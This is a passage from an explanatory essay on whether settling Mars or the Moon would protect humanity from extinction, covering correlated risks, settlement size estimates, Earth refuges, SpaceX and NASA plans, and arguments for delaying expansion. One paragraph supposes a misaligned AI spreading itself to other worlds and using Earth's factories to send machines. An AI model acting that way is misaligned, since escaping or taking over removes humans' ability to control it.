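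Asteroids and supervolcanoes are local dangers, but if Ord is right that natural extinction risk is below one in a thousand per century, they account for at most 0.1 percentage points of the 1%. If every danger that people create were common to all settled planets, the bottom row of the table would apply. Whether a settlement would be a eucatastrophe therefore depends mostly on how well it protects people from human-made dangers.

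*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum essay, quotes Ord's view that disease, war, tyranny and bad values are partly correlated across planets, so if one planet suffers them, others are somewhat more likely to. He thinks misaligned AI and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached, are almost completely correlated. Ord concludes that settling space would not be enough to eliminate existential risk.

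The essay questions this for misaligned AI, because an AI that sends itself to another world doesn't automatically take it over. Settlers could refuse to run software from Earth. But a settlement with few workers would have strong reasons to use the most capable AI available, and an AI that controlled Earth's factories could send machines as well as messages. It seems safer to treat most of this risk as common.

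Distance gives better protection from disease. The journey to Mars takes about six months, so most infections would become apparent before a ship landed, although someone could design a pathogen with a long incubation period or deliberately carry one to the settlement. A nuclear war on Earth might spare a neutral settlement, but one that belonged to either side could become a target.

### What self-sufficiency requires

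A settlement that needs supplies from Earth provides almost no insurance. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues point out in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019) that such settlements will die out when civilisation on Earth does. Estimates of how many people a Mars settlement needs range from 22 to a million, largely because they describe different kinds of settlement.

The lowest figure comes from a simulation described in Live Science's *Just 22 people are needed to colonize Mars*. The simulated settlers received regular supplies from Earth and started with seven years' worth of nuclear energy. The settlement counted as a success if at least ten people were still alive after 28 years. A settlement like this would not outlast a disaster on Earth for long.

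Jean-Marc Salotti, an astronautics researcher in Bordeaux, estimated that an autonomous settlement needs at least 110 people, and later told Live Science that 22 could not sustain one. His calculation compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours the settlers have. Someone living alone would have to grow food, maintain the air supply, generate power and smelt metal. People in larger groups can share equipment and specialise, so each has less to do. Salotti assumes that the group can spend about 31% of its total time on work, after allowing for sleep, meals, rest, children and old people. With 110 people, the necessary work just fits into that time. This is a rough minimum for a well-organised group with few industries, and one serious accident could leave too few hours to keep everyone alive.

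The rocket company SpaceX wants to build a much larger settlement on Mars. According to SpaceX's *Mars & Beyond*, a self-sufficient city would need more than a million people and millions of tonnes of cargo, delivered by several thousand ships. A million people could plausibly make computer chips, advanced medicines and rockets, but 110 could not. People on Earth could replace a lost village of 110, but the villagers could never resettle Earth because they couldn't build or repair rockets. In the model's most favourable case, such a village therefore raises expected survival to at most about 189 centuries, not 925.

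SpaceX advertises cargo delivery to the Martian surface at $100 million per tonne, starting no earlier than 2028. At that price, delivering a million tonnes would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. A city would be affordable only if the price fell enormously.

### Refuges on Earth

People could get some of the same insurance from isolated refuges on Earth. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2020) summarises a paper by Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra. They think a refuge in space could be exceptionally well isolated but very expensive, and suggest cutting the cost by adding refuges to missions that would fly anyway for science, politics or commerce.

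The same three researchers proposed "surface independence" as the standard for a refuge, meaning that its occupants can survive without relying on the Earth's surface. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* finds that islands meet this standard only partly, because ships and aircraft can reach them. But a very remote island with underground or underwater shelters could protect people from some catastrophes better than a mainland bunker.

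*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* scores island nations from 0 to 1 on how well they could preserve a technological civilisation through a catastrophic pandemic. Australia scores highest (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58). Preparations in Australia and New Zealand might also help people there survive a nuclear winter. A refuge may not need to be an island. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams found that China and Western Australia worked as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19.

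Beckstead (2015) is more doubtful about refuges. Submarine crews, existing shelters and isolated peoples already provide some protection, and many catastrophes would do either too much damage for a refuge to help or too little for humanity to need one. This existing protection also weakens the case for settling Mars, because a second planet adds less if some people on Earth would survive anyway. But a city on Mars could survive some disasters that would destroy every refuge on Earth.

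*Should we colonize space to mitigate x-risk?* (Nick D. and Rob S., 2019) judges that space settlements and closed "lifeboats" on Earth give similar protection against most existential risks. Lifeboats are cheaper and less likely to break down, but they are easier to shut down, since a government can save money by closing a bunker that nobody has ever needed. People whose home is on Mars have their own reasons to keep it going. However, the settlement has this advantage only once it is self-sufficient, because until then a government on Earth can stop sending ships.

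In the model's most favourable case, a refuge on Earth that saved humanity from half of all local disasters would raise expected survival from 100 centuries to about 182. A self-sufficient second planet would add far more, but people could probably build the refuge decades sooner and for a tiny fraction of the cost, so it is the better first step for anyone who mainly wants insurance.

### Plans for the Moon and Mars

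In February 2026 Elon Musk announced that his company SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He thought this might take less than 10 years, compared with more than 20 for a city on Mars. Ships can leave for the Moon every 10 days, but for Mars only every 26 months, so engineers can correct mistakes much faster on the Moon. *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) notes that he had recently planned to send five uncrewed ships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. It says a city that could survive without supplies from Earth is still in "the realm of science fiction".

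Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, reports that Elon Musk hopes to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. Musk admitted that this number was outrageous, given that only about a dozen people have ever been to the Moon.

These plans depend on Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket. It reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, but the company cut the flight short for safety, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). Two weeks later, Jones wrote in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026) that the rocket still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly full missions to the Moon and Mars.

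NASA is also concentrating on the Moon. Four astronauts flew around it in the spring of 2026, and the agency plans to practise docking with new landers in Earth orbit in summer 2027 and to land people in 2028. ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base* (2026) reports that the first launch for a planned base near the south pole should take place by the end of 2026. Such a base would depend on Earth for a long time.

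The Moon may be quicker to settle, but it offers worse insurance than Mars. It is only two days away, so travellers could bring an infection before anyone noticed symptoms. Its nights last about two weeks, so crops might need artificial light and a lot of power. Musk says fuel is relatively scarce there. A Moon base could still teach people skills they would need on Mars.

### From one settlement to many

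The expansion argument depends on settling far more than one other planet. Baum and colleagues describe a few small, self-sufficient settlements as a "small tail" at the end of humanity's trajectory, because they might survive after Earth becomes uninhabitable but would add few people. If settlements instead grow to rival Earth and then found others, civilisation's size is multiplied by roughly the number of settled planets. Our galaxy may contain billions or tens of billions of Earth-like planets, and stars will keep shining for about 10¹⁴ years.

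Whether starting sooner helps depends on what eventually stops the growth. Suppose the number of settled planets doubles every century until a fixed date, when the expansion of the universe has put all the others out of reach. Starting a century late then leaves civilisation permanently half as large as it would have been. But if growth stops only when every reachable planet is full, a late start doesn't change the final size.

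Baum and colleagues, like Ord, think a civilisation's size may instead grow in proportion to the cube of time. If it expands this way for a million years, starting a century late reduces its final size by only about 0.03%. As Bostrom concluded in "Astronomical Waste", the chance that people settle space at all matters far more than when they start.

A first settlement could therefore be a eucatastrophe on the expansion argument only if it greatly improved the odds of wide settlement. Suppose a widely settled future is worth 1,000 and a future close to Earth is worth 1. Expected value rises almost tenfold if a city on Mars raises the chance of wide settlement from 5% to 50%, but by only 25% if the city raises it from 40% to 50%.

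Settling other planets may have a large effect partly because the opportunity might not last. Baum and colleagues think survivors of a global collapse might not rebuild industry, which arose only once and may have depended on cheap fossil fuels that people have now burned. A self-sufficient settlement founded before the collapse could keep the necessary knowledge and machines in use. Its people would also have experience of living in space and perhaps a wish to go further.

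But a first settlement wouldn't necessarily lead to others. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and then nobody travelled that far from Earth again for more than fifty years. Superintelligence could also make a small settlement largely irrelevant to expansion, since it could design the ships whether or not anyone lived on Mars. Baum and colleagues suggest that it may be worth developing transformative technology before making extensive efforts to settle space. Because a self-sufficient city is so far off, the development of AI will probably affect the odds of wide settlement much more than the first city does.

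### The case against settling space

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that expansion into space is itself an existential risk. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* explains that he wants humanity to restrain its ambitions and thinks that people who present space as a refuge ignore serious and likely dangers. He bases his predictions on geopolitics, the study of how states compete for territory. *Not so dark skies*, a reply to the book in The Space Review, reports that he would rule out settlement altogether, or at least for several centuries so that people have time to improve their habits.

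New weapons are one danger, since a ship that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. A technology meant to remove a small natural risk could therefore create a larger human one. Settlers might also come to see Earth as a foreign power, and each world could fear that the other would strike first. Futurism's *Phantom Menace* quotes a review by Bleddyn Bowen, who teaches international relations. He thinks Deudney may be a little too pessimistic, but finds Deudney's description of one kind of space enthusiasm as an "expensive suicide cult" less absurd than it sounds.

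Baum and colleagues expect conflict to become more likely once people have filled the available space. Early settlers can use empty planets without fighting anyone, but later populations may divert resources to defence and conquest. Messages between stars take years, which would rule out some military tactics.

The two-planet model can be used to estimate how much added risk would cancel the benefits of settlement. Suppose rivalry between the planets creates a new risk of a war that kills everyone on both. If most of the original risk was local, as in the top row, settlement at least doubles expected survival as long as the new risk is below about 0.39 percentage points per century, and still has some benefit up to about 0.89 points. If most of the original risk was common, as in the bottom row, a new risk of just 0.1 points cancels the whole benefit. So Deudney doesn't have to show that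 war between planets is likely. If a second planet gives little protection from AI and other human-made dangers, even a small risk of such a war makes settlement harmful on balance.

Settlement could also spread suffering, which matters most to people whose priority is reducing it. Baum and colleagues point out that space is less hospitable than Earth and might suit oppressive regimes. On Mars, for example, a government could threaten to cut off its opponents' air.

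The philosopher Phil Torres has also argued that settling space could have terrible consequences. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that strategy for the future should account for the risk of vast suffering. But it argues that Torres's "Hobbesian" picture, in which everyone has reason to fear everyone else, is largely flawed. It warns that taking such arguments too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

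Deudney's critics also question whether restraint would work better. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), an opponent's review of Deudney's book, praises most of the book as careful scholarship but finds little support for the claim that his policies would have better results. Someone would have to keep every country and company from settling space for centuries, and an authority strong enough to do that could itself be dangerous.

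Even so, a temporary delay could be worthwhile. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, waiting three centuries carries about a 3% chance of extinction. A second planet would remove only part of this risk, so the delay would reduce the expected value of a very long future by at most about 3%. Waiting would be justified if it made that future more than about 3% better, perhaps by giving people time to agree on how to prevent wars between planets. A permanent ban is much harder to justify for anyone who values a large future.

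Some objections to settling other planets are unrelated to catastrophe. The philosopher Ian Stoner argued in 2017 that colonising Mars would violate a duty to conserve things of scientific interest. Gottlieb, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, takes no position on whether this duty exists, but argues that other considerations would make colonisation permissible. If protection from extinction is one of them, its weight depends on how much protection a settlement would provide.

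### Delaying claims on space

People could try to get the insurance of a second planet while postponing the riskier parts of expansion. Forethought's essay on how to make the future better gives two reasons to delay large claims on space resources. First, the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country or company with a brief technological lead could seize enough of it to outgrow all its rivals permanently, without fighting anyone. Second, almost all the resources people could ever use are outside the solar system, and how they are first divided could have very lasting effects.

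The essay lists several ways to restrict claims on space resources. Governments could ban owning or using certain resources, or require international approval for each claim. They could also rely on non-binding agreements, such as the Artemis Accords, or on widely shared norms. Some rules could take effect only when needed, for example once AI begins to drive explosive technological progress or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The economic trigger would need a careful definition, since much of today's space economy consists of satellite services for people on Earth.

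A small change to a new law or treaty might be enough at first. The essay suggests a clause that would forbid travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, without international agreement. Another version would allow such travel only if inspectors had verified that its purpose was scientific. Forethought thinks such a clause could pass with little resistance, because the people who negotiate space law consider rapid expansion extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. For the same reason, they don't discuss larger proposals seriously.

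A rule about other stars wouldn't stop anyone from building a city on Mars. Rules within the solar system are harder to write, because a million settlers would need local ice, metal and land. It is also unclear which private uses are already forbidden by the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space. The United States currently takes a very permissive view of private extraction. Negotiators could set a limit that leaves room for a self-sufficient city but prevents anyone from capturing a large share of the Sun's energy. A city would need so much less than this that the limit wouldn't have to be precise, but countries would have to agree on it before one of them became powerful enough to ignore the others.
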